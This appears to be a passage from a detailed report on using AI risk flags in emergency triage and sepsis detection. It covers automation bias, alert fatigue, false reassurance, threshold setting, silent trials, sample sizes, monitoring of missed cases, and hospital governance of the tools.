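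The experiment on wording is harder to interpret. Stigmatising phrases did more damage than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Alexander describes the two as versions of the same idea, but the examples that UT Southwestern gives are not equivalent. One pair sets "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The first patient is in treatment and the second injected heroin that day, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of the medical facts. The direction of the error is still troubling, because recent injecting should, if anything, raise the priority of someone who may have a serious infection.

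The researchers added each detail only to the patient who went on to deteriorate, so giving that patient a lower priority always counted as an error. But some details might go with lower risk on average. For example, frequent visitors may come in with minor problems more often than other people do. Even a perfectly calibrated model would then lower their risk estimates, and some of them would still deteriorate. To find out whether a model lowers the estimates too much, a hospital would have to compare predicted and observed risk among all its frequent visitors, including those who stayed well.

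The models also chose between two patients rather than flagging patients above a risk threshold. With a flag, the same effect would harm only patients whose predicted risk is close to the threshold. At a 5% threshold, a label that lowered a patient's predicted risk from 30% to 25% would not affect the flag, but one that lowered it from 6% to 4% would remove the flag and leave the patient in the waiting room.

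## How nurses and doctors respond to flags

Staff can respond badly to flags in three ways. *Alert fatigue* is ignoring flags because most of them are false or irrelevant. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have changed the decision, for example when a nurse moves an obviously well patient up the queue because of a flag. *False reassurance* is being less vigilant because no flag has appeared.

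Many researchers treat false reassurance as a kind of automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, for instance, calls following wrong advice a commission error and failing to act without a prompt an omission error. At triage, the commission error is accepting a false flag, which causes over-triage, and the omission error is false reassurance, which causes under-triage. Alert fatigue also causes under-triage, but only of patients whom the nurse would have under-triaged without the model, whereas false reassurance can harm patients whose urgency the nurse would have recognized without it.

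In the hypothetical department of 10,000 visits, nurses working without the flag assign level 1 or 2 to 172 of the 200 patients with the dangerous condition. The table shows what happens when the department adds its flag, assuming that the model's errors are independent of the nurses'. "Relaxing" means assigning level 3 or below to an unflagged patient who would otherwise have got level 1 or 2.

| How nurses respond | Sick patients left at level 3 or below | Other patients moved up unnecessarily |
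|---|---|---|
| No flag in use | 28 | 0 |
| Act on every flag | 6 | 676 |
| Act on half the flags | 17 | 338 |
| Act on every flag, relax with a third of unflagged patients | 17 | 676 |
| Act on half the flags, relax with a third of unflagged patients | 28 | 338 |

In the last row, the department misses as many sick patients as it did before buying the software. The fractions of one half and one third are invented, and if nurses relax, they would also assign an urgent level to fewer healthy patients. But the model misses 40 of the sick patients, and nurses alone would have caught 34 of those, so even modest relaxing can undo most of the benefit.

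### Answered and ignored alerts

Most of the field data come from sepsis alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians typically respond to only 6% to 45% of the alerts from decision-support systems, unless the hospital assigns staff to the job. The response rate was much higher in the paper's study of TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Over two years, TREWS raised alerts on 31,591 of 469,419 hospital visits. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three.

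Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they answered. Using patient records, researchers later identified sepsis in about 51% of the patients whose alerts clinicians had confirmed and about 13% of those whose alerts they had answered but not confirmed, so the clinicians' judgement added a good deal of information. But clinicians did not confirm 29% of the answered alerts for patients with sepsis, although some of those patients may have become septic only later.

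The best-known result on TREWS, from 2022, is that patients with sepsis whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than those whose alert was not confirmed in that time. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom it had identified before anyone gave them antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. In the two-year records, prompt confirmation was also associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner.

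This comparison can't show that the alert saved lives, because every patient in it had an alert. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients who lacked the usual symptoms or who were severely ill in other ways. The group without prompt confirmation therefore contained more of these patients, who might have done worse anyway. Adjusting for recorded differences helps, but the records don't include every reason a doctor hesitated.

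Randomised studies suggest that an alert's effect depends heavily on what staff must do next. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports a trial in which hospital staff started seeing a septic-shock alert at randomly ordered times. The share of patients who got early treatment was 39.0% in one condition and 38.9% in the other. Another study randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis and combined a flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. A pharmacist who is expecting to prepare a drug is harder to ignore than an on-screen alert, though the two alerts also differed in other ways.

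### Measuring alert fatigue

Hospitals often measure alert fatigue by the *override rate*, the share of alerts that staff dismiss or don't follow. This is a poor measure because it doesn't show whether staff were right to dismiss the alerts. In the hypothetical department, 14% of flags are correct, so a nurse who dismisses 86% of them may have dismissed only the incorrect flags, or may have dismissed every correct one. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to tell whether alert fatigue was present. The paper recommends looking for a sustained fall, from a known baseline, in how often staff respond to alerts that deserve a response.

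Staff also dismiss alerts for reasons other than fatigue. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* dismissed Epic's alert when it conflicted with their own assessment, interrupted urgent work or concerned a patient already under evaluation for sepsis. Suppressing alerts for patients already under evaluation would fix the last of these problems, but raising the threshold would not.

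There is still decent evidence that the number of alerts affects how clinicians respond. At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were less likely to answer an alert promptly after many alerts in the previous 24 hours, and more likely to dismiss one in the evening or at night. Clinicians who had recently used the tool were 22% more likely to answer promptly, so some exposure seems to help. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10, though the data were partly self-reported.

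Giving an alert system more information can make its alerts more acceptable to clinicians. In August 2024, the two San Diego emergency departments that used COMPOSER switched to the version with a language model that reads clinical notes. The share of alerts that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, according to *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026). The time to antibiotics did not change significantly. But the average number of alerts per month nearly doubled, from about 127 (2,539 over 20 months) to about 247 (1,978 over 8 months). Staff were therefore probably rejecting more alerts each month than before, even though they rejected a smaller share.

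### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The experiment closest to emergency triage found little automation bias. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and a limited time to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion, neurosurgery or both. The clinicians had no AI help for some cases, saw a summary of the findings for others, and saw a summary followed by a predicted risk and a recommendation for the rest. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

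The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). In 31 decisions, clinicians had answered correctly before seeing a wrong recommendation, and they changed only 2 of those answers. In 66 decisions, they had answered wrongly before seeing a correct recommendation, and they corrected only 15. Under time pressure, these clinicians mostly kept their first answer, whether right or wrong.

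Part of the overall improvement may be due to chance. Clinicians saw the same kind of summary in both groups of cases before any recommendation appeared. Yet among the answers they settled on at that stage, 64% were right in cases where a recommendation was to follow, compared with 55% in cases with only the summary.

Other experiments have found much stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

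| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training in AI doesn't prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment by researchers in Pakistan, who recruited 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomised them to error-free or deliberately flawed advice from ChatGPT on six invented cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

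Neither of these comparisons includes people working without AI, so the gaps combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, avoids this problem by recording each person's answers before and after the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students), a much smaller loss than the mammography figures suggest.

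Timing probably explains some of the difference between the experiments. The trauma clinicians had usually answered before the recommendation appeared, whereas the radiologists saw the suggestion while forming an opinion. A triage flag that appears while the nurse is still taking the history is more like the suggestion in the mammography experiment.

### When no flag appears

False reassurance is harder to study because nothing happens on the screen and the software records no response. In the radiography experiment, students' accuracy on images that showed disease fell by 3.4 points after the AI's feedback, possibly because some of them gave up a correct suspicion when the AI found nothing.

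A nurse can reasonably take some reassurance from a missing flag. In the hypothetical department, 20% of patients with the condition get no flag, compared with 90% of patients without it, so a missing flag multiplies the odds of the condition by 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. A nurse's initial estimate of 10% should therefore fall to 2.4%, and an estimate of 30% should fall to 8.7%, which is still above a 5% threshold.

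Even this overstates how far the nurse should relax, because the calculation assumes that the model has independent information. The model mostly uses what the nurse has already considered. A nurse who counts a normal heart rate once in her own estimate and again through the missing flag will be too confident. A flag for one condition also gives little information about others, so a patient with no flag for aortic dissection may still be having a stroke.

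### "A human makes the decision"

A common argument for the safety of flags is that a model can't harm a patient while a nurse or doctor makes the final decision. The argument needs four premises:

1. The human has time to check the flag.
2. The human has information that the model lacks.
3. The human can tell when the model is wrong.
4. The human is free to disagree.

Nurses and doctors may have little time to check a flag. A triage nurse in China has three to five minutes to gather the information and assign a triage level, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. In a third of the trauma experiment's decisions that were due to have a recommendation, clinicians had answered and moved on before it appeared. The FDA also doubts that people can review time-critical advice properly. The law firm Cooley's *Automation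 Bias and Clinical Practice* objects that the agency's guidance supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 aviation paper. The best reply to the concern about time is that the nurse doesn't need to check the diagnosis, because accepting a flag means only that a doctor sees the patient sooner, and the doctor does the checking. This is a good reply for a department with a few flags per shift, but with many flags the doctor runs out of time to check them.

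Clinicians do have information the model lacks. A nurse can see that a patient is grey and sweating, and one emergency doctor told Henry and colleagues that the system can't help with information it doesn't have. But extra information can mislead, as the detail about lifting boxes did in the case of the man with the aortic dissection. Similarly, the TREWS clinicians dismissed correct alerts more often when the usual symptoms were missing, which is when a flag could add the most.

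On average, though, clinicians' judgement seems to improve on the alert, as the TREWS confirmations suggest. The Yale nurses who often agreed with their triage tool also did better than the tool alone. But Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

The mammography results are strong evidence against the premise that clinicians can tell when the model is wrong, and clinicians may not realize that they can't. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time with correct AI advice and 40.0% with incorrect advice, but their confidence did not track whether the advice was correct. Errors in a flag's predicted risk are also hard to notice, because one patient who turns out to be well doesn't show that a prediction of 8% was wrong. A nurse would need to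 follow hundreds of flagged patients to discover that the real frequency was 4%.

The best counterevidence comes from the trauma clinicians, who may have had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Correct advice changed 23% of their wrong answers, while wrong advice changed only 6% of their right ones. However, the 6% represents just two decisions.

*Freedom to disagree.* Clinicians reject a high proportion of alerts, so they do disagree with software, but they may not all feel equally free to do so. Some participants in the trauma experiment worried that they could lose their colleagues' trust or face legal trouble if they ignored a recommendation, and a surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency. Another resident replied that doctors already learn to disagree with test results.

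The working atmosphere probably matters too. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a survey of nine Shanghai emergency departments, links nurses' willingness to use an AI triage tool to whether they feel safe speaking up, but nurses who are willing to use a tool may not be willing to overrule it. If a nurse overrules a flag and the patient collapses, the record looks bad for the nurse, but nurses rarely have to explain accepting a false flag. Fear of blame therefore pushes nurses towards over-triage when the software recommends more urgency, and towards under-triage when it recommends less.

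Human review can catch errors, but a hospital can't assume that it will. That assumption is weakest when a busy nurse must quickly reject a recommendation to lower a patient's urgency.

### What to show on the screen

A *number* gives the nurse the most precise information, but 8% may look reassuring to someone who doesn't know that the usual risk is far below 1%. Showing the threshold or the average risk beside it would help. Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians, most of whom wanted to see the probability, the recommended treatment and the patient data on which both were based.

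A category or recommendation is quicker to use. The trauma experiment only weakly supports giving one. A summary with a recommendation clearly beat no help, while a summary alone did not, but the difference between the two kinds of help was not statistically significant. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations, some because they didn't trust how the system had been trained.

*Reasons for the score* are popular in principle, but the clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed had little time to look at them and did not think that understanding the model's logic in a given case would change their decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can even increase trust in wrong advice. Reasons that the nurse can verify at once are probably more useful. For example, "takes insulin" prompts a quick blood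 sugar test, unlike a chart of 40 weighted variables. One TREWS hospital had the software hold each alert until there was a sign of organ damage, because doctors wanted something they could check. This made the alerts easier to trust but delayed them, which makes the approach unsuitable for triage flags.

Nurses may mistake an *"indeterminate"* label for low risk, and the San Diego studies did not measure how often they do. "No estimate, assess as usual" would be clearer. A general warning about AI errors may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested this with 175 students who classified invented tissue samples, and found that a warning made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

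The software could also ask the nurse to commit to a judgement before seeing the flag. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians work through diagnostic cases, either seeing an AI's opinion first, answering before they saw it, or using only conventional resources. The groups scored 85%, 82% and 75% respectively. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but seeing the AI's opinion first led to better final diagnoses and next steps.

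That result doesn't settle the question for triage. The AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it, so deferring to it was usually a good strategy. The trial did not test deliberately wrong advice, and each case took more than ten minutes. Earlier research that Mastrianni and colleagues review suggests that people who commit to an answer before seeing advice are less likely to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong.

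Having the nurse choose a triage level before seeing any flag takes no extra time, because the nurse has to choose a level anyway and the software can hold back the flag until then. It also limits false reassurance, since the nurse chooses without knowing whether a flag will appear. The model should make its estimate without seeing the nurse's choice, because an estimate that copies the nurse's is no use as a second opinion. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, when the AI received the physician's answers before giving its own, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

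### Flags that can only raise urgency

A *raise-only* flag can move a patient from level 3 to level 2 but never the other way. If a nurse accepts a wrong flag, a doctor soon sees the patient and finds that the early evaluation wasn't needed. The error takes up the doctor's time and makes other patients wait longer. A raise-only flag can still lead to under-triage if its absence falsely reassures the nurse, but it never recommends a less urgent level.

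When software can also lower urgency, as the tool at Yale can, automation bias causes under-triage, which is more dangerous than the over-triage it causes with a raise-only flag. A nurse who correctly suspects a dissection may accept the software's recommendation of level 3. The patient then returns to the waiting room, and staff may not discover the mistake until he collapses.

A recommendation to lower urgency also needs a different threshold, because the nurse's concern is evidence. In Boston's younger group, nurses gave level 1 or 2 to 86% of patients with the condition and 31% of those without it. At those rates, an urgent level from the nurse multiplies the odds of the condition by 0.86/0.31, or about 2.8. If the model estimates a 4% risk for such a patient without using the nurse's level, the real risk is about 10%. Lowering the patient's urgency because 4% is below the 5% threshold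 would be a mistake. The model's estimate would have to be below about 1.9% for the real risk to be under 5%. The correction would be smaller if the nurse and the model relied on the same information.

A raise-only flag always adds to the number of urgent patients, which is a reason to let software lower urgency too, but a model that predicts only one condition can't justify doing so. In the hypothetical department, nurses give level 1 or 2 to about 2,730 patients who have neither the condition nor a flag. Moving them all down, along with the 34 unflagged patients at those levels who do have the condition, would avoid about 80 urgent assessments for each extra missed case. That might appeal to a hospital that accepts 19 unnecessary assessments to avoid one miss, but many of the 2,730 patients have some other emergency, which is why the nurse gave them an urgent level. Lowering urgency is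 easier to justify with a tool that predicts critical illness of any kind, provided the hospital follows up the patients who are moved down.

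## Local testing, monitoring and switching a flag off

A hospital that installs a flag is relying on tests that someone else ran on other patients. It needs to test the flag on its own arrivals before showing it to staff, monitor it once it is live, and decide in advance what results would justify switching it off. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies, published general guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. In it, they tell hospitals to check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork, but they give no sample sizes or error limits, so each hospital has to work those out.

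### Defining the condition and the action

The hospital first writes down what counts as a case, precisely enough for two people reading the same record to agree. For the aortic flag, a case might be a dissection confirmed by a scan, an operation or a post-mortem within 30 days of the visit. If the hospital skips this step, it may compare its own results with a vendor's figures for a different condition. At Mass General Brigham, the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, depending on the definition.

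It also writes down who must do what after a flag, and how soon. If the rule is that a senior doctor examines the patient within 15 minutes, it is better to find out now whether one is in the building at 3 a.m. The required action also affects the threshold, because an unnecessary examination costs much less than an unnecessary scan.

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data but staff don't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025, which varied widely in what they called the method and why they used it. There are no formal guidelines for these trials, which Lana Tikhomirov, one of the researchers, calls concerning in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), because AI models can be unpredictable when they haven't been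 thoroughly tested in real settings. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) identify a major gap in evidence of local performance, fairness and safety.

A silent trial can expose faults that a test on old records would miss. For example, a record may show when a nurse took a blood pressure reading but not that the reading reached the software twenty minutes later. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) lists delays, missing data, the share of patients covered and accuracy at the intended stage of care as things to test in a silent trial. Because nobody acts on the flag during the trial, it can't show whether the flag helps patients or how much unnecessary work it causes.

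Performance often, but not always, drops in silent trials. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes software that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. In a silent trial on 884 notes from May to July 2025, the software did worse than it had on older records. The researchers attributed this to changes in documentation and in the mix of cases. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial covering 1,052 admissions at a London children's hospital in 2024. The model distinguished short stays from long ones with 78% accuracy, similar to its earlier test result.

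There is some evidence that hospitals benefit from this caution. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined 14 groups of algorithms that predict when inpatients will deteriorate, and found that those tested in both a silent trial and a pilot were associated with lower mortality. The pattern is weak because only four groups reported fewer deaths, and only one of those reductions was statistically significant. Hospitals that test carefully may also do other things that lower mortality.

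Another advantage of a silent trial is that the flag can't yet influence who gets tested or treated, so the hospital should keep the results as its baseline. In the US, an ethics board can usually review such a trial through a shorter process, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, although it must also decide whether the software is a medical device. The team should agree beforehand what to do if it discovers that a patient with a high predicted risk has been sent home. Calling the patient back is probably right, but the team must then record that the model influenced that patient's care.

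### How many cases a test needs

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on the number of patients who have the condition, however many others pass through the department. With *n* cases and a measured sensitivity *s*, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

*s* ± 1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*)

Suppose a department sees 150 patients a day, 2% of whom have the dangerous condition, and measures a sensitivity of 80%. The last three columns give the time it would need to collect the cases. The figures for acute aortic syndrome use the rate in southern Sweden, about one case in 6,400 visits.

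| Cases | 95% interval | All patients | A group making up a tenth of patients | Acute aortic syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 62–98% | 1 week | 10 weeks | 2.3 years |
| 200 | 74–86% | 10 weeks | 22 months | 23 years |
| 800 | 77–83% | 9 months | 7 years | 94 years |

After ten weeks the hospital knows the flag's overall sensitivity fairly well. For the smaller group it has only 20 cases, so it can't rule out that the flag misses more than a third of that group's cases. (The Wilson interval, which is more accurate than the formula for so few cases, puts sensitivity between 58% and 92%.) A subgroup audit therefore has to continue long after the flag goes live, and a hospital that reports "no significant difference between groups" after ten weeks has learned very little about whether they differ. For a condition as rare as dissection, no single hospital can measure sensitivity soon enough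 to be useful.

Specificity and predictive value take much less time to measure. If the flag performs as in the earlier example, ten weeks are enough to estimate its specificity to within about 0.6 percentage points and to place its predictive value between 12% and 16%.

Calibration matters most near the threshold, so the analyst should check it separately there. Suppose 500 patients in the silent trial had predicted risks between 4% and 6%, and 25 of them (5%) had the condition. The confidence interval runs from about 3.1% to 6.9%, so a hospital that flags at 5% is treating a missed case as between 13 and 31 times as bad as an unnecessary flag. This range is wide around the intended 19, but it rules out the twofold errors that would matter most.

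*External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* shows why each site needs its own check. Researchers tested a Ugandan triage model at two Kenyan hospitals, using an 8% threshold at both. Sensitivity was 93% at one hospital (95% confidence interval 89% to 96%) and 81% at the other (74% to 88%), where the admission rate was about half as high. Adjusting the model's intercept improved the calibration curve, but the researchers then needed new thresholds to get the best sensitivity and specificity. A hospital that chose its threshold to reach a target sensitivity therefore has to choose it again after recalibrating, while one that set it by weighing the harm of missed cases against that of false alarms can keep it but should expect sensitivity to change.

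### Setting the threshold and recording the reasons

Once a hospital has local results, it can convert its cost ratio into a threshold and see how many flags and misses that threshold would produce. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for choosing thresholds during silent running. It was proposed as a framework for supervising AI agents that arrange care, such as a patient's move to a nursing facility. The software starts from a cautious default and records what it would have done. Clinicians who did not design the process then judge a sample of cases, with extra ones from near the threshold. If they disagree, the hospital records the disagreement as a sign that the rule is unclear. The owner of the process weighs misses against the burden of alerts, chooses a threshold and writes down why. If staff later override too many alerts, the threshold goes back to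 silent running until clinicians have judged new cases.

Most of this would suit a triage flag, but two numbers would need to change. ClinGuard's default of 0.9 is a cutoff for the software's confidence, so a hospital that used it as a cutoff for predicted risk would flag almost nobody. Wu and colleagues say nobody has validated the suggested minimum of "a few hundred" cases as a general rule, and it is too small for a rare condition. If 2% of arrivals had the condition, 300 consecutive arrivals would include about six patients with it.

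ClinGuard is also only a design so far, and no patient's care has depended on it. The researchers ran it on stored and synthetic records. It approved none of the 674 transactions in the main test set, so they could not measure how it treats proposals that deserve approval. The case for its procedure rests on the reasoning behind each step.

Its best idea may be the record that the hospital keeps for each threshold, which lists the current value, the permitted range, the patients it applies to, the cases that clinicians judged, the reasons, the person who approved it and the date of the last recalibration. For the aortic flag, the entry might give a threshold of 5% and a range of 3.2% to 9.1%, because the senior staff judged a missed case to be 19 times as harmful as an unnecessary urgent evaluation and would accept any ratio from 30 to 1 down to 10 to 1. Two years later, a new head of department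 could tell that the 5% came from a judgement about harm and was not the vendor's default.

### Release in stages

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends following the silent trial with a workflow pilot and then a study of outcomes with a concurrent comparison group. For a triage flag, the pilot might cover one team's day shifts to learn whether the message reaches the right person, whether nurses understand it, and what happens when the doctor is busy with someone else. A hospital group can then switch the flag on across several emergency departments in random order, which gives a fair comparison and takes little more effort than any other order.

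*Alert to Action* describes an earlier example at Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana. Ochsner tested Epic's sepsis model on its own patients for six months, sorted them into four levels of risk, and interrupted staff only for the top two. It then ran a pilot. Ochsner went ahead because the AUC was no worse than in Epic's own population. Comparing AUCs was a reasonable first check, but it does not replace checking calibration near the threshold.

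The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* calls for explicit "go/no-go thresholds" before a tool goes live. The team should write these before it sees the results of silent testing. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on the project will tend to judge the results good enough.

### What to monitor

| Measure | Problem it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per shift | Different patients, a broken data feed, a faulty update | It doesn't show whether the flags are right |
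| Positive predictive value | Overstated risk | Early treatment can prevent the outcome and make a correct flag look false |
| Missed cases found later | Low sensitivity | Many misses never come to light |
| Time to evaluation, flagged and unflagged | Flags that staff ignore, or long delays for everyone else | A daily average hides the busy hours |
| Calibration by group | Wrong risks for some patients | Small groups take years to yield enough cases |
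| Overrides, with reasons | Alert fatigue, redundant flags | Staff may have been right to override |

Counting flags is the quickest way to detect a problem, and it doesn't require diagnoses. The department with 150 arrivals a day expects about 120 flags a week, and the count will usually vary by chance between 100 and 140. A week with more than 150 deserves an investigation. Too few flags are just as suspicious. A shift of 50 patients should produce about six flags. A shift with none would happen by chance only about once in five months, so it more likely means that data have stopped reaching the model.

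Reading a sample of flags can reveal causes that totals don't show. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a review at a children's intensive care unit in Michigan, which found that sepsis alerts fired more than twice as often as they should have and that routine respiratory treatments prompted about 15% of them. Some repeat alerts appeared because nurses had not completed a form the way the software required. Raising the alert threshold would have been a poor fix for either problem.

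### Counting the cases a flag misses

Missed cases are the hardest item in the table to count, because doctors look for the disease mainly in flagged patients. Researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*.

In the hypothetical department, the flag catches 160 of 200 cases. Suppose the hospital finds out about only 10 of the 40 missed patients, because those 10 return or die there. It will count 170 cases and calculate a sensitivity of 94%, although the real figure is 80%. If it found out about none of the 40, it would calculate a sensitivity of 100%.

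The Houston test of Epic's first sepsis model was less exposed to this, because doctors looked for sepsis in many patients who had no alert. Ostermayer and colleagues found 3,180 cases of sepsis among 138,702 visits with no alert. But they counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a blood culture and an antibiotic. If one in 200 of the remaining unflagged patients had sepsis that nobody suspected, the model's sensitivity over the whole stay would fall from about 41% to 37%.

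A hospital can estimate how many cases the flag misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged patients. If reviewers follow up 1,000 of the department's 8,860 unflagged patients and find five with the condition, the estimate is about 44 missed cases and a sensitivity of 78%. Because five is a small number, the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 92%. Repeating the review every few months narrows the range.

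Reviewers will find more cases per hour of work by taking extra patients from just below the threshold, but they must then weight the results. If they follow up half of the patients just below the threshold and a tenth of those at lower risk, each case in the first group counts as two and each case in the second as ten. They also have to look beyond the notes from the visit, because a doctor who believed the patient had a strained muscle will have recorded that. Later visits, death records and a telephone call after 30 days are more informative. Scanning a random sample would give a definitive answer, but few doctors would expose people to radiation and injected dye for a risk of less than half a percent.

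### Owners, updates and outages

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a paper from Duke University's health policy institute, recommends that every tool have two owners inside the hospital, one who knows the clinical work and one who knows the technology. This applies to bought software too, because a vendor can't see what happens in the waiting room. A separate team should oversee the owners, with no shared members if possible. Someone must also reassign the roles when people leave, which is easy to forget.

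Hospitals need a way to get reports of harm to these owners. Patients rarely know that a model affected their place in the queue, so they can't complain about it. Duke Health added a marker for AI involvement to its ordinary safety report form. When staff use the marker, an AI reviewer and the tool's clinical and technical owners join the usual investigation.

The clinical owner or an on-call deputy should be able to pause the flag at once, since staff can fall back on ordinary triage. Changing the threshold should take longer. Under ClinGuard, a safety and operations board has to approve any new value, and the software rejects values outside the permitted range. The vendor should not be able to change the threshold remotely, nor should a manager be able to change it on a crowded night.

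Settings around the model, such as alert muting, need the same control as the threshold. Wong and colleagues, who tested Epic's revised sepsis model in four health systems, advise hospitals to silence some alerts to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting that model for a time after each alert, its hour-by-hour AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, and muting then hides the later, correct one. An emergency department that recalculates risk while patients wait could lose correct alerts in the same way if it mutes repeat flags.

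A software update can change who gets flagged even if the number of flagged patients stays the same. The Joint Commission and CHAI want vendors to tell hospitals about changes that might call for an unplanned check. ClinGuard suggests a practical way to do that check. The hospital stores a set of past cases and runs the new version on all of them before release. The set includes some cases that must trigger the software, some that must not, and some with too little information for any answer. For a triage flag, a clinician would review the patients who gain a flag, and a named person would have to approve each loss of a flag. If the model itself has changed, it should also go through another silent trial.

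During an outage, the main danger is that nurses take the absence of flags as a sign that patients are at low risk. The screen should show that the flag is off. When the software is working again, it should calculate the risk for everyone still waiting, and staff should be told to check the list. The same applies when an essential input, such as the feed of vital signs, is missing.

### Michigan's pause in April 2020

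Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to set limits in advance and to prepare a fallback workflow for when a tool goes offline. The University of Michigan stopped its sepsis alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, a case that shows what such limits could add. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* attributes the decision to the hospital's clinical AI committee, so a body with the authority to act already existed.

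Alert counts Wong and colleagues later collected from 24 hospitals suggest that monitoring could have prompted Michigan's pause sooner. For eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 9% or 10% of inpatients had an alert on a given day. The share was 11% in the second week of the outbreak, 15% in the third and 21% in the fourth. A 12% limit would have triggered a review about a week before the pause. These are averages, and Michigan's own numbers may have changed differently.

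Digital Health Insights attributes the pause to false alerts, but the counts from the 24 hospitals aren't enough to confirm that. A hospital that turns its alerts off should keep the model running silently so it can find out whether the alerts were wrong or merely too many, and whether it is safe to bring them back.

### Hospitals that can't test

Many hospitals skip local testing. In 2023, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to a *Health Affairs* study reported by Healthcare Dive. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test. Testing has probably become more common since then.

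An obvious objection to this procedure is that a small hospital can't carry it out. Slides on CHAI's guidance for community health centres, published by CHCANYS, an association of such centres in New York State, list weak data systems, overstretched compliance staff and little bargaining power with vendors. They add that these centres' patients are at higher risk from biased models, so the centres may have the most reason to test even though they are among the least able to.

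Recent guidance is meant to reduce this work. In May 2026, the Coalition for Health AI (2026) released playbooks with basic controls for organisations of any size, and the Joint Commission followed with a voluntary certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that the certificate covers how a hospital manages AI and does not validate any product. A certified hospital could therefore still be using a badly calibrated flag.

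A small emergency department needs a long time to measure a flag's sensitivity, but it can measure much else sooner. With 30 visits a day, it would need 11 months to collect 200 cases of a condition that affects 2% of its patients. In three months it would see about 310 flags, enough to estimate a predictive value of 14% with a range of 10% to 18%. It could use a spreadsheet to count flags and measure waits from the first week.

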